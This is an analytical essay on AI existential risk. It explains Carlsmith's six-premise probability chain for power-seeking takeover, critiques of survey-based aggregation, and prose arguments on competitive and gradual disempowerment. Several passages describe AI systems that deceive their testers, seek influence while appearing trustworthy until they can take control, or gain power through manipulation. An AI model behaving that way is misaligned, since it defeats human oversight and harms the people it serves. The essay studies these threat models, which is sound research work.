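# Why arguments for competitive and gradual AI catastrophe rarely come with step-by-step probabilities

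## What a step-by-step probability estimate is and what it requires

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued in several ways that advanced artificial intelligence could cause one. The best-known argument concerns misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals seize power from humans. Other arguments concern structural risk, which comes from incentives and interactions among many actors rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault. For example, companies and states might compete until nobody controls the result, or AI might replace people in the economy, the state and culture until humans permanently lose their influence.

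Writers on misaligned takeover have sometimes split their argument into steps, given each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplied. This report calls that method premise decomposition. Writers on competition and gradual displacement have mostly argued in prose instead. Seeing how the calculation works where it has been done helps explain why it is so rarely applied to structural risk.

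### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. For events A and B the definition is

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

In words: of all the cases in which A happens, this is the share in which B happens too. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). To add a further event, treat "A and B" as a single event and repeat the move:

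P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of events. The conditional probabilities account for any dependence between the events, so the rule does not require them to be independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of another unchanged.

Suppose that heavy rain falls on 30% of winter nights, that a river overflows on 20% of those rainy nights, and that water gets into a cellar on half of the nights when both happen. The chance of all three is 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 3%. Now suppose that the river also overflows on 1% of nights without heavy rain, so that its overall rate is 6.7%. Multiplying the chance of rain by this overall rate would give 2% for rain and overflow together, but the right answer is 6%. The overall rate is already low because most nights have no heavy rain, so multiplying it by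 the chance of rain counts those nights twice.

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate rates, so the probabilities in an AI forecast are subjective and express how confident a person is. The chain rule still applies to them. If a person's confidence in a whole story differs from the product of their conditional confidences in its parts, their views are inconsistent.

### Carlsmith's six premises

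The standard example of a step-by-step probability estimate is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. The report is about systems he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and its model of the world represents fairly accurately what it would gain from power over people.

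The table sets out his argument, with 2070 as the deadline. The short labels come from *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), a philosopher's critique of one line of support for the argument. Each entry in the last column is the product of the probabilities from the top row down to that row.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
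|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
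| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith gives reasons for each number, some in much more detail than others. The 65% for Possibility is his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. His doubt about Incentives is that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the useful work. He discusses Alignment Difficulty at the greatest length. Developers using current machine learning select systems for measurable behaviour without directly controlling their objectives, which makes a fully safe system hard to build. But the premise concerns only how a system behaves in the circumstances it will actually meet, and testing should expose many unsafe systems before deployment,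 unless they deceive their testers.

For Power Seeking, he supposes that misaligned systems that are tempting to use are within reach, and expects the less careful actors to use them. He weighs this against smaller, earlier accidents that would serve as warnings, and everyone's strong interest in avoiding trillion-dollar mistakes. He gives Disempowerment only 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far less severe than humans losing control. He admits he has thought little about the last premise.

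He also tried a shorter version of the argument, putting Possibility at 65%, Alignment Difficulty at 35% and a single final step, from deployment to existential catastrophe, at 20%. The product is again about 5%. Alignment Difficulty is worded almost the same in both versions, but its probability drops from 40% to 35% because the shorter version no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. Without those incentives, a flawed system is less likely to look worth deploying.

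Carlsmith calls these figures unstable. When he used low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He says his main purpose was to make disagreement productive.

These estimates are also old. The 5% dates from April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, which is the latest revision in the report, but he left the 2021 premise probabilities as they were. Because he had given a probability for each premise, readers can narrow down what changed. Raising either Possibility or Power Seeking to 100% and changing nothing else would have brought the product to only 7.9%, and doing the same for Incentives or Catastrophe would have raised it less. Only Alignment Difficulty or Disempowerment could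 have brought the total above 10% alone, and either would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. So unless he gave more weight to routes outside the chain, he changed his mind either a great deal about one of those two steps or somewhat about several steps.

### Conditional and unconditional premises

Thorstad restates the six premises as unconditional claims and notes the change in a footnote. The change doesn't interfere with his purpose, which is to ask whether certain mathematical theorems support Alignment Difficulty and Power Seeking. If all six premises are true, the conclusion follows, and a critic can challenge any of them on its own.

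Carlsmith's percentages would be seriously misleading if copied next to premises restated without their conditions. His 40% for Disempowerment is the probability that damage from misaligned systems grows into a permanent loss of human power, given that people can build these systems, that they have strong reasons to, that safe versions are much harder to make, and that some systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. Without those conditions, his numbers imply a 5.4% probability that misaligned power-seeking will disempower humanity by 2070, which is lower because this cannot happen if, for example, nobody builds such systems.

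The opposite mistake is to estimate each premise's probability without assuming the earlier premises are true, then multiply the estimates anyway. If we assume for simplicity that each premise can be true only if the earlier ones are, a person who shared all of Carlsmith's beliefs would give 65%, 52%, 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and 5.1%, the figures in the last column of the table. Their product is about 0.003%, or one chance in 38,000. This is the same error as in the river example, repeated over more steps, and it makes beliefs that imply a 5% risk look like a reason to ignore the subject.

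### What others did with the published chain

Once the premises were published with a probability for each, other people could say which ones they disputed. Thorstad sorts existing objections by the premise they attack. Doubts about the technology bear on Possibility, doubts about who would pay for it bear on Incentives, and philosophers who hold that a future without humans need not be worse are denying Catastrophe. He himself disputes the idea that agents with almost any goal will find power useful, and he objects that finding power useful is far from being willing to disempower humanity to get it. In the table, this objection would lower the probabilities for Alignment Difficulty and Power Seeking without changing the other rows.

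Open Philanthropy asked other AI safety researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a version of the calculation that the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project later built in Analytica, a visual modelling program. Users set the probability of each premise with a slider, see the product, and can compare it with the products implied by the reviewers' answers. The reviewers' median was 9.15%, but their estimates varied enormously. A few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept the six steps. Another regrouped the steps into three, gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, and arrived at roughly 77%.

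Good Judgment, a forecasting company, collected probabilities for the premises and written reviews from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. It also asked them three questions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive, and one about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI that had escaped control. The last question helps check the method because it gives a second estimate of nearly the same outcome as the premises. If a forecaster's two estimates differ widely, either the steps miss something or one of the answers should be reconsidered.

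Identifying where people disagree does not always bring their views closer together. In a separate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI safety specialists debated the risk and remained far apart, even though they agreed on many quantitative predictions about future AI. *A Model-based Approach* attributes this to a diffuse scepticism about abstract arguments with many steps. A person can accept plausible probabilities for every premise and still distrust the result of multiplying them, and a step-by-step estimate has no input for that distrust.

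The most disputed use of the chain replaced each single probability with a spread of values. The Analytica modellers did this by fitting a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise. "Dissolving AI Risk", an earlier essay they discuss, did something similar with a survey, in which 42 readers of websites on AI risk gave probabilities for the steps of a modified version of Carlsmith's argument. A computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated the process 5,000 times. A little over half of the products were below 3%. The essay's headline figure was their geometric mean of odds, which was 1.6%.

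That figure is the geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The geometric mean is the 5,000th root of all 5,000 odds multiplied together. This method gives much more weight to values close to zero than the ordinary average does, and long products of uncertain probabilities include many such values. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 products was about 9.6%. Neither figure is directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because the survey assumed that AGI would be invented, set no deadline and counted only catastrophes from AI that had escaped human control.

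Critics answered that the geometric mean of odds is the wrong summary for the question. If a hazard's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the bad outcome happens 25% of the time over many such cases, and a sensible bettor would use that figure. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. Defenders replied that it is a reasonable way to pool the opinions of forecasters who hold different evidence on one question, and the essay's author said that the shape of the distribution mattered more than any single average. That is a fair point, but readers would still remember the 1.6%.

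The Analytica modellers show where the apparent fall in risk comes from. Starting with Carlsmith's own numbers, they widened the uncertainty around all six premises together. The median of the product fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. The reason lies in a standard identity, in which E stands for the mean and cov for the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

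E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

When the uncertain quantities are independent, their covariance is zero, and the mean of their product equals the product of their means however wide the spread. A wider spread makes the typical product smaller, but a few very large products offset this. *A Model-based Approach* therefore calls the reduction "only an illusion" for anyone who wants the probability of catastrophe, since that probability is the mean. The essay had taken its technique from a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why humans have detected no other civilisations. The shift is real in that paper because they wanted the chance that the number of civilisations in the galaxy falls below one, which depends on the share of very low values.

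Another problem remains even with the ordinary mean. Drawing each answer from a different person treats the answers as unrelated, but someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random, step by step, lowers the average to 2.6%. The survey data show a smaller effect of the same kind. With each respondent's answers kept together, the ordinary mean of the totals was 17.3% instead of 9.6%, and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3%. A survey of 42 self-selected readers cannot settle how large the risk is, but read consistently, their answers imply a probability about ten times the headline figure.

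### What the method requires

These exercises all depend on features of the takeover argument that make a chain of probabilities possible. The estimator needs a defined outcome, steps in a set order, conditional probabilities that a person can judge, and a chain that leaves out few important routes to the outcome. Misaligned takeover meets each of these requirements only in part, so it differs from structural risk in degree.

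A step-by-step estimate first needs a clearly defined outcome. If one person's steps multiply to 5% and another's to 50%, they disagree only if they mean the same event, and ideally they could agree afterwards on whether it had happened. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Because this definition depends on value judgements, he separates the factual claim that nearly all humans permanently lose power from the claim that this loss would be catastrophic. A reader who rejects the value judgement can stop at the Disempowerment step, where the product is 5.4%. The factual part is also vague, though less so. Carlsmith says his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market, and researchers at a workshop on the Analytica model wondered whether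 money spent on defending against AI systems should count towards the trillion dollars of damage.

The chain rule works in any order, since P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B). Order matters to the person making the estimate, because a later event is far easier to think about once the earlier ones are specified. Takeover has a fairly natural sequence in which people build the system, deploy it, lose control of it and fail to get control back. Some takeover scenarios fit this sequence badly. The workshop participants discussed a system that appears aligned and acquires its power by entirely legitimate means, and a quiet coup carried out through manipulation and economic pressure. Neither scenario requires a trillion dollars of visible damage before the loss of control. Later events can also affect earlier steps. Carlsmith expects accidents to lead to product recalls, regulation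 and perhaps international agreements, which would change the incentives to build and deploy that the earlier premises have already fixed.

Conditional probabilities can be well defined and still be very hard to judge. According to the workshop notes in *A Model-based Approach*, the premises before Power Seeking leave open whether well-behaved APS systems also exist. To give a single number for Power Seeking, a forecaster has to weigh worlds where such systems already help with defence, worlds where early accidents have provoked a strong response, worlds where a dangerous system appears too suddenly for any response, and worlds where progress is slow but every system is misaligned. People give a number when asked, but it is harder to tell how much thought went into it. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of really imagining that the earlier premises are true among the hazards of the method. Whether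 such hazards systematically push estimates downwards is a separate dispute.

A chain covers one path to an outcome, so if there are other paths, the product is a lower bound on the outcome's probability. Carlsmith says this applies to his own figure, because someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy one that looked unattractive. He would add only a percentage point or two for such power-seeking scenarios, so the chain still gives a fair idea of the risk he set out to estimate.

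The correction becomes large when the question is about AI catastrophes in general. His estimate leaves out scenarios in which AI gives the wrong people power, and those in which misaligned systems do terminal damage without seeking power. A scenario model in *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* is meant to cover every kind of AGI-driven catastrophe, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. It gives about 6% for existential catastrophes through loss of control over an AGI system and about 12% for all AGI-related existential catastrophes, so half of the estimated risk would lie outside the category to which the takeover chain belongs. These figures are no firmer than the other numbers here, but someone who accepted them could not treat the missing routes as negligible.

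The chain includes some structural risk, and the rest is among those missing routes. Competition is one reason Carlsmith gives for his numbers on Alignment Difficulty and Power Seeking, because he expects less responsible actors to deploy risky systems and pressure others to do the same or get left behind. His chain includes that pressure only where it leads to an AI system seeking power. The workshop participants thought takeover was hard to separate from structural risk for a related reason. They described rapid technological or social change that spirals into existential catastrophe without a power-seeking system or a bad actor. Power Seeking and Disempowerment could both be false in such a future, and the six-premise calculation would then count it among the 95% of cases in which the catastrophe it covers does not occur.

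## How the competitive and gradual arguments are built

Writers who describe AI catastrophes not caused by a single power-seeking system have mostly used illustrative stories, claims about incentives, taxonomies and diagrams of interacting systems. Most of their texts combine at least two of these. None of the main texts gives a probability for the catastrophe or for any step towards it, though some express likelihoods in words.

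### Stories about competition

One of the best-known stories is *What failure looks like*, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published online in 2019. In it, AI spreads through the economy in a fairly ordinary way while people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want.

The first part of his story depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure over a short period and goals that are not. A campaigner can learn by trial and error which messages persuade a voter to back a candidate, but not whether that candidate would help create the society the voter wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure. Companies pursue profit, which in time mostly means manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints,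 eventually by suppressing them. For a while people notice such failures and correct them, but the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand that job to systems with measurable targets of their own. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Meanwhile, many people are getting richer, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

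The second part is about AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence has good reason to perform well so that it gets used. It also gains by appearing trustworthy if developers favour systems that do. Such systems cooperate until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many failures at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures that leaves the AI systems in control.

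This second part describes a misaligned takeover, although many systems take part in it. In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording had led readers to imagine a future in which no robot army seizes power, and Christiano agreed that he had communicated the end state badly. The structural risk is therefore mostly in the first part, and Shulman doubted that the partial failure described there could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, and that people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything.

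*What failure looks like* contains no percentages. Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he gives a reason on each side. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a much narrower target. But training modifies systems gradually, so developers might get roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to gain by seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

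His replies to readers come closer to giving probabilities. He describes his median outcome as one in which people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Taken literally, this means he gives success at least an even chance. His median outcome if they fail is that they still solve enough of the problem to stop AI systems from killing them, at least for a long time. Together these begin a two-step estimate, with the second judgement conditional on failure. He does not divide the failure itself into steps.

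Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, built his own story around competition between companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), technology firms sell software that advises managers, who discover that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that rely on it overtake the rest. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They abandon human-run banks because they are slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Consumers enjoy cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people are certain that the companies do not serve their long-term interests, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually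 use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humans die out.

Critch then tells the story again with engineers automated before managers. In a third version, the banks automate themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports until countries with looser rules attract the companies and the stricter countries give way. All three versions end in extinction. He calls their shared pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, with different people leading at different moments. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In the production web, the pressure to produce more and faster keeps the process going in a similar way, by removing slow methods wherever they occur, including those that depend on people.

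The three versions make the process easier to see, but they are weak evidence about how often it would end in disaster, because one author invented all of them and chose the same ending each time. All three also assume that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training that turn out to conflict with human survival, which competition alone does not guarantee. A fully automated company whose systems faithfully served its shareholders could compete in the same market and still spend its profits as the shareholders wished. The danger then depends on whether such companies are possible, whether they can keep up with the others, and whether what their shareholders want is good for everyone else.

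It is also hard to estimate the probability of stories like these by multiplying the probabilities of their steps. Christiano remarks that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. Someone who assigned a probability to every event in the first version of the production web would get a tiny product, partly because the story specifies that managers lose their jobs before engineers. Critch claims that this detail makes no difference to the outcome. A fair estimate would have to drop the details that can vary and keep the conditions that every version needs, such as continued pressure to automate, regulators who fall behind, and company objectives that conflict with human needs. Critch describes these conditions but does not compile them into a list.

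### Selection pressure and a taxonomy of responsibility

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, used a general mechanism instead of a particular story in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that traits pass to later generations, and that some traits help individuals spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all these conditions because developers will produce many different agents and base new ones on old ones, and companies and armies will copy the agents that help them win. He expects this competition to favour agents that deceive people, gain power and put their own spread ahead of human interests.

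This claim about incentives explains why harmful traits might become common even if no developer wants them. Giving each of the conditions a high probability would be easy but would reveal little about the risk, because dog breeding meets them too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and the result is mostly friendly dogs. The risk from AI depends mainly on how far competition would limit the buyers' and regulators' freedom to choose safe agents over effective ones. Hendrycks argues that this competitive pressure is strong but does not measure it.

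Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used a different form of argument in *TASRA* (2023), short for "Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI". *TASRA* sorts large-scale harms into six types, based on whose actions lead to them, whether those people act as a unit, and whether they act deliberately. The first type is harm for which responsibility is spread so widely that nobody in particular is accountable, such as the production web. In the second and third, an AI system has a bigger or a worse effect than its makers expected. In the fourth, its makers knowingly accept the harm as a side effect of what they want. In the fifth and sixth, criminals or states use AI as a weapon.

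An exhaustive taxonomy would be a useful start for a calculation, since an estimator could give each type a probability and check that nothing was missing. Critch and Russell use theirs to find neglected dangers and possible remedies, and they illustrate the types with stories instead of estimates. They also classify risks by responsibility rather than mechanism. Competition helps spread responsibility thinly, but it can also lead a company to accept harm knowingly, so structural risk does not fit neatly into one of the six types.

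### Harms that weaken society together

Other writers start from harms that already worry people, such as disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks, and ask whether these could add up to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

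She compares them using systems analysis, the study of how parts of a larger whole affect one another. A disturbance spreads along the links between the parts, grows as failures cause further failures, and may push the whole past a threshold after which it changes abruptly. In the decisive case, a single source disturbs almost every part at once. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disturb one area, such as the economy, politics or the military, and the disturbances strengthen one another where they meet.

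Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. These percentages are fictional details, not forecasts. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Weakened markets crash, riots follow, and years of fabricated news have left people too distrustful to cooperate. Governments are busy with their own emergencies, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

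Three diagrams accompany the argument. One plots severity against time for both hypotheses, with a sudden jump for the decisive case and an uneven climb for the accumulative one. Kasirzadeh explains that its time axis has no units and is only illustrative. The other two show parts of society as shapes joined by lines, with bolder lines for stronger effects in the decisive case. These two show which effects she has in mind. To calculate anything from them, someone would also have to specify how strong each link is, how quickly it works and where the thresholds lie, and she leaves the thresholds for other work.

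Her argument is weakest in the step from disaster to permanent disaster. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or unrecoverable collapse. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how COVID-19 grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but societies recovered from it, so it does little to show that a worldwide shock would be permanent. Even at the end of the 2040 story, irreversible collapse is a serious possibility but has not happened.

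Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, breaks a related argument into three claims in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause harm in several distinct ways. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would have caused alone. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

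His argument depends mostly on INTERACTION. He looks for ways AI could reduce society's general ability to deal with problems, instead of examining the harms in pairs. Rising inequality could lead to unrest and weaker governments. Constant emergencies could exhaust institutions, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people, protected from the effects, could have less reason to act, and disinformation could prevent agreement on what the problem is. If any of this happens, every other harm from AI becomes harder to contain.

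From there Bales sees three ways to reach an existential catastrophe. Power could become so concentrated that a few people or states keep control for a very long time. Competing groups could delegate so many decisions to AI that humans no longer steer society. Or a society weakened by these crises could be easier for power-seeking AI to take over. Carlsmith's premises also concern this last route, so Bales's argument partly adds to the takeover argument and partly offers an alternative to it.

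### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument that requires neither a takeover nor a sudden collapse. They think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. An ordinary person can buy coffee because she has money, which she gets mainly by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI did the work instead, wages would no longer give people this influence over what the economy produces.

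The paper lists several reasons why companies would make the change. Firms that keep close human oversight would lose to firms that do not. An AI system is easy to copy, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but they face few equivalent burdens for AI. People who think AI will soon do a job also stop training for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes AI more necessary.

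The argument about states has the same structure. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and work in government offices, which gives citizens leverage. The evidence that this leverage weakens when governments need citizens less comes from rentier states, which are funded mainly by oil revenue or other income from abroad. An AI-powered state could collect its revenue from automated companies and police its population with machines that always follow orders.

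Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture draws on the theory of cultural evolution, which studies how ideas and practices spread, compete and die out. Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems could create and spread ideas for one another, a harmful idea could persist without healthy human communities to support it.

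They then consider whether one system could keep another in check, and warn that this can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job. This eases the economic problem, but citizens now depend on the government, which no longer depends on them. This part of the paper includes a diagram of how the economy, culture and the state influence one another. Like Kasirzadeh's diagram, it shows the links but not how strong they are.

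The introduction states the whole argument as six numbered claims. In these claims, "alignment" means how well a system satisfies what people want, whether the system is an AI or something as large as an economy. The last column of the table describes the logical form of each claim.

| Claim | Content | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large societal systems serve human preferences fairly well, but not automatically | Description of the present |
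| 2 | They do so because people steer them deliberately and because they rely on human labour and thought | Explanation of the present |
| 3 | If they rely on people less, people can do less to keep them aligned | Conditional |
| 4 | Where they already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | Tendency |
| 5 | The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others | Interaction |
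| 6 | If they become more and more misaligned, humans would probably end up disempowered, and with enough disempowerment this would be an existential catastrophe | Conditional, with a value judgement |

Carlsmith's argument also has six premises, but Kulveit and colleagues attach no probabilities to theirs. Instead, they write that incremental progress in AI "poses a substantial risk", that misalignment "can" spread, and that the final result "would likely" follow.

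The lists also contain different kinds of claims. Several of Carlsmith's premises describe events that will either happen by 2070 or not. The six claims in the table do not include the prediction that AI will replace most human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues argue for that elsewhere in the paper, when they discuss incentives. Someone could accept all six claims and still expect humans to keep their influence, because they think governments will limit the replacement or people will prefer to deal with other people.

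### What the authors say about numbers

Kasirzadeh has written most directly about why numbers are missing. Her paper lists several meanings of "risk", including a possible unwanted event, its cause and its probability. She uses the word to mean the cause, and says that the probabilistic meaning deserves a separate investigation. She also doubts that numerical estimates are reliable, because data about unprecedented dangers are scarce and threats with so many aspects are hard to express as a number.

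Her most specific reason applies only to the accumulative hypothesis. Accumulative risks involve complex interactions over time, which makes them "harder to model mathematically" than scenarios in which a single event triggers the catastrophe. She still asks for new methods of calculating how small risks combine, and recommends computer simulations. She also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one.

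Kasirzadeh's remark about this difficulty is a good explanation for the lack of simulations, but a weaker one for the lack of subjective probabilities. Carlsmith gave his premises probabilities without a mathematical model of how an AI system takes over the world. A person can do the same for a gradual process that nobody knows how to simulate, as long as its steps are clear enough to judge.

Kasirzadeh also answers critics who might think her subject is too complex to predict at all. She argues that complexity is an advantage, because her approach describes the world more realistically than a story about a machine that makes paperclips. Realism is a good reason to study a subject, but it does not make estimation easier, since each added interaction is another quantity that someone has to judge.

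At least one researcher has tried to simulate gradual disempowerment. Sahoo's short workshop paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), represents it as a set of quantities that change one another over time. In the model, institutions focus on visible crises, lose the experts who could plan ahead, and hand more decisions to AI, which leaves them with still fewer experts. In the simulation, human capacity to govern falls too low to recover in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if governments adopt standard safeguards such as ways to contest AI decisions.

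These results are lengths of time, not probabilities. They describe how quickly the loss happens if the world works as the model does, but estimating the risk would also require knowing how likely the world is to work that way. The simulation shows that a researcher can express such an argument in equations, but a single workshop paper is weak evidence for the particular dates.

Bales leaves out probabilities for a different reason. He explains that a writer who builds a threat model can either assess claims about the future or assume them, and he chooses to assume them. He makes three assumptions, which he calls plausible but does not argue for. The first is that the world is multipolar and human-driven, with many governments, companies and people holding power and no single actor able to ignore all the rest. The second is that change stays slow enough for humans to understand it, at least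 with the help of AI tools. The third is that nobody builds AI agents with unlimited ambitions.

His argument therefore concerns the probability of a catastrophe given all three assumptions. He doesn't estimate that probability or the chance that the assumptions hold. He says he aims to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve more study, and he compares this to NASA engineers examining how a mission could fail without claiming that it will.

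He also limits the evidence he considers. When he discusses cyberattacks, for example, he sets aside the possibility that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because he is interested in the worst outcomes. That is a reasonable way to explore a danger, and he says that a full evaluation would have to include the benefits. But a reader who estimated probabilities from his discussion alone would be relying mainly on evidence from one side.

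Kulveit and colleagues discuss measurement more than probability. They point out that nobody has an outside standard for judging how well a whole economy or culture serves people. They suggest tracking labour's share of output, AI's share of output, the share of major company decisions made by AI systems, and the share of popular media created by humans. These figures could help measure how much influence people have lost. A forecaster would also need to judge how much loss is too much and whether people would react before that point.

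### Youth, discipline and purpose

The absence of numbers might also have less to do with the subject than with the people who write about it. This literature may be younger, and someone may eventually divide its arguments into steps. That is conjecture, and the dates only partly support it, because at least two of the stories have been available for as long as the takeover premises. Christiano's essay is two years older than Carlsmith's report, and Critch's author page dates his post to 31 March 2021, only weeks before Carlsmith made his estimate.

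However, the takeover argument was made in prose long before anyone gave it premises with probabilities. Kasirzadeh traces the idea of machines taking control to Samuel Butler in 1863 and Alan Turing in 1950, and credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with drawing systematic attention to it from 2002. This history makes it plausible that the competitive and gradual arguments lack such probabilities because they are newer, especially *Gradual Disempowerment*, which dates from 2025, but it doesn't show that anyone will calculate them.

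A related guess is that the writers follow the habits of the disciplines they draw on. Critch connects his idea to sociology and to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape behaviour. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on it and comments online as tkgilbert, explains that the roles people hold and the structure of a market matter more in such processes than what any one firm does. Hendrycks uses evolutionary biology, Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, and Kulveit and colleagues use economics, political science and the theory of cultural evolution.

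These fields all study why a certain type of situation tends to produce a certain type of result. Someone trained to ask that question might not think to ask how likely one unrepeatable event is by 2070. However, no author says that these fields discouraged them from giving probabilities. Several of the fields are also highly mathematical, so borrowing from them does not by itself explain the lack of numbers.

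The authors' backgrounds don't fit this guess well. According to his author page, Critch has worked as an algorithmic stock trader and has been offered university posts in mathematics, so he was able to estimate a probability. One of Kulveit's co-authors, Deger Turan, lists an affiliation with Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts. Bales, who works in a philosophy faculty, wrote out his premises without probabilities, but Carlsmith, who also trained in philosophy, gave a probability for each of his.

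Christiano was also willing to give numbers in conversation, so a general dislike of them does not explain why his story lacks step-by-step probabilities. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This estimate already accounts for the chance that people succeed. It is an average loss of value, not a probability of catastrophe, so a 20% loss could mean a one-in-five chance of losing everything or a larger chance of losing less. He gave it for the problem as a whole and did not derive it from the steps of his story.

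The best-documented explanation is that these writers had aims other than estimating probabilities. Christiano told a reader in the discussion of his essay that he was only trying to clarify what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. He wanted to describe a world without extra dangers such as war or very sudden progress, so that readers who doubted those dangers could still consider the basic problem. Critch writes that his post is mainly meant to communicate problems. Kasirzadeh wants to identify a second causal pathway beside the familiar one, and Bales wants to show that the pathway he describes deserves attention. All these aims require a clear mechanism, and a list of percentages would have given critics something else to argue about.

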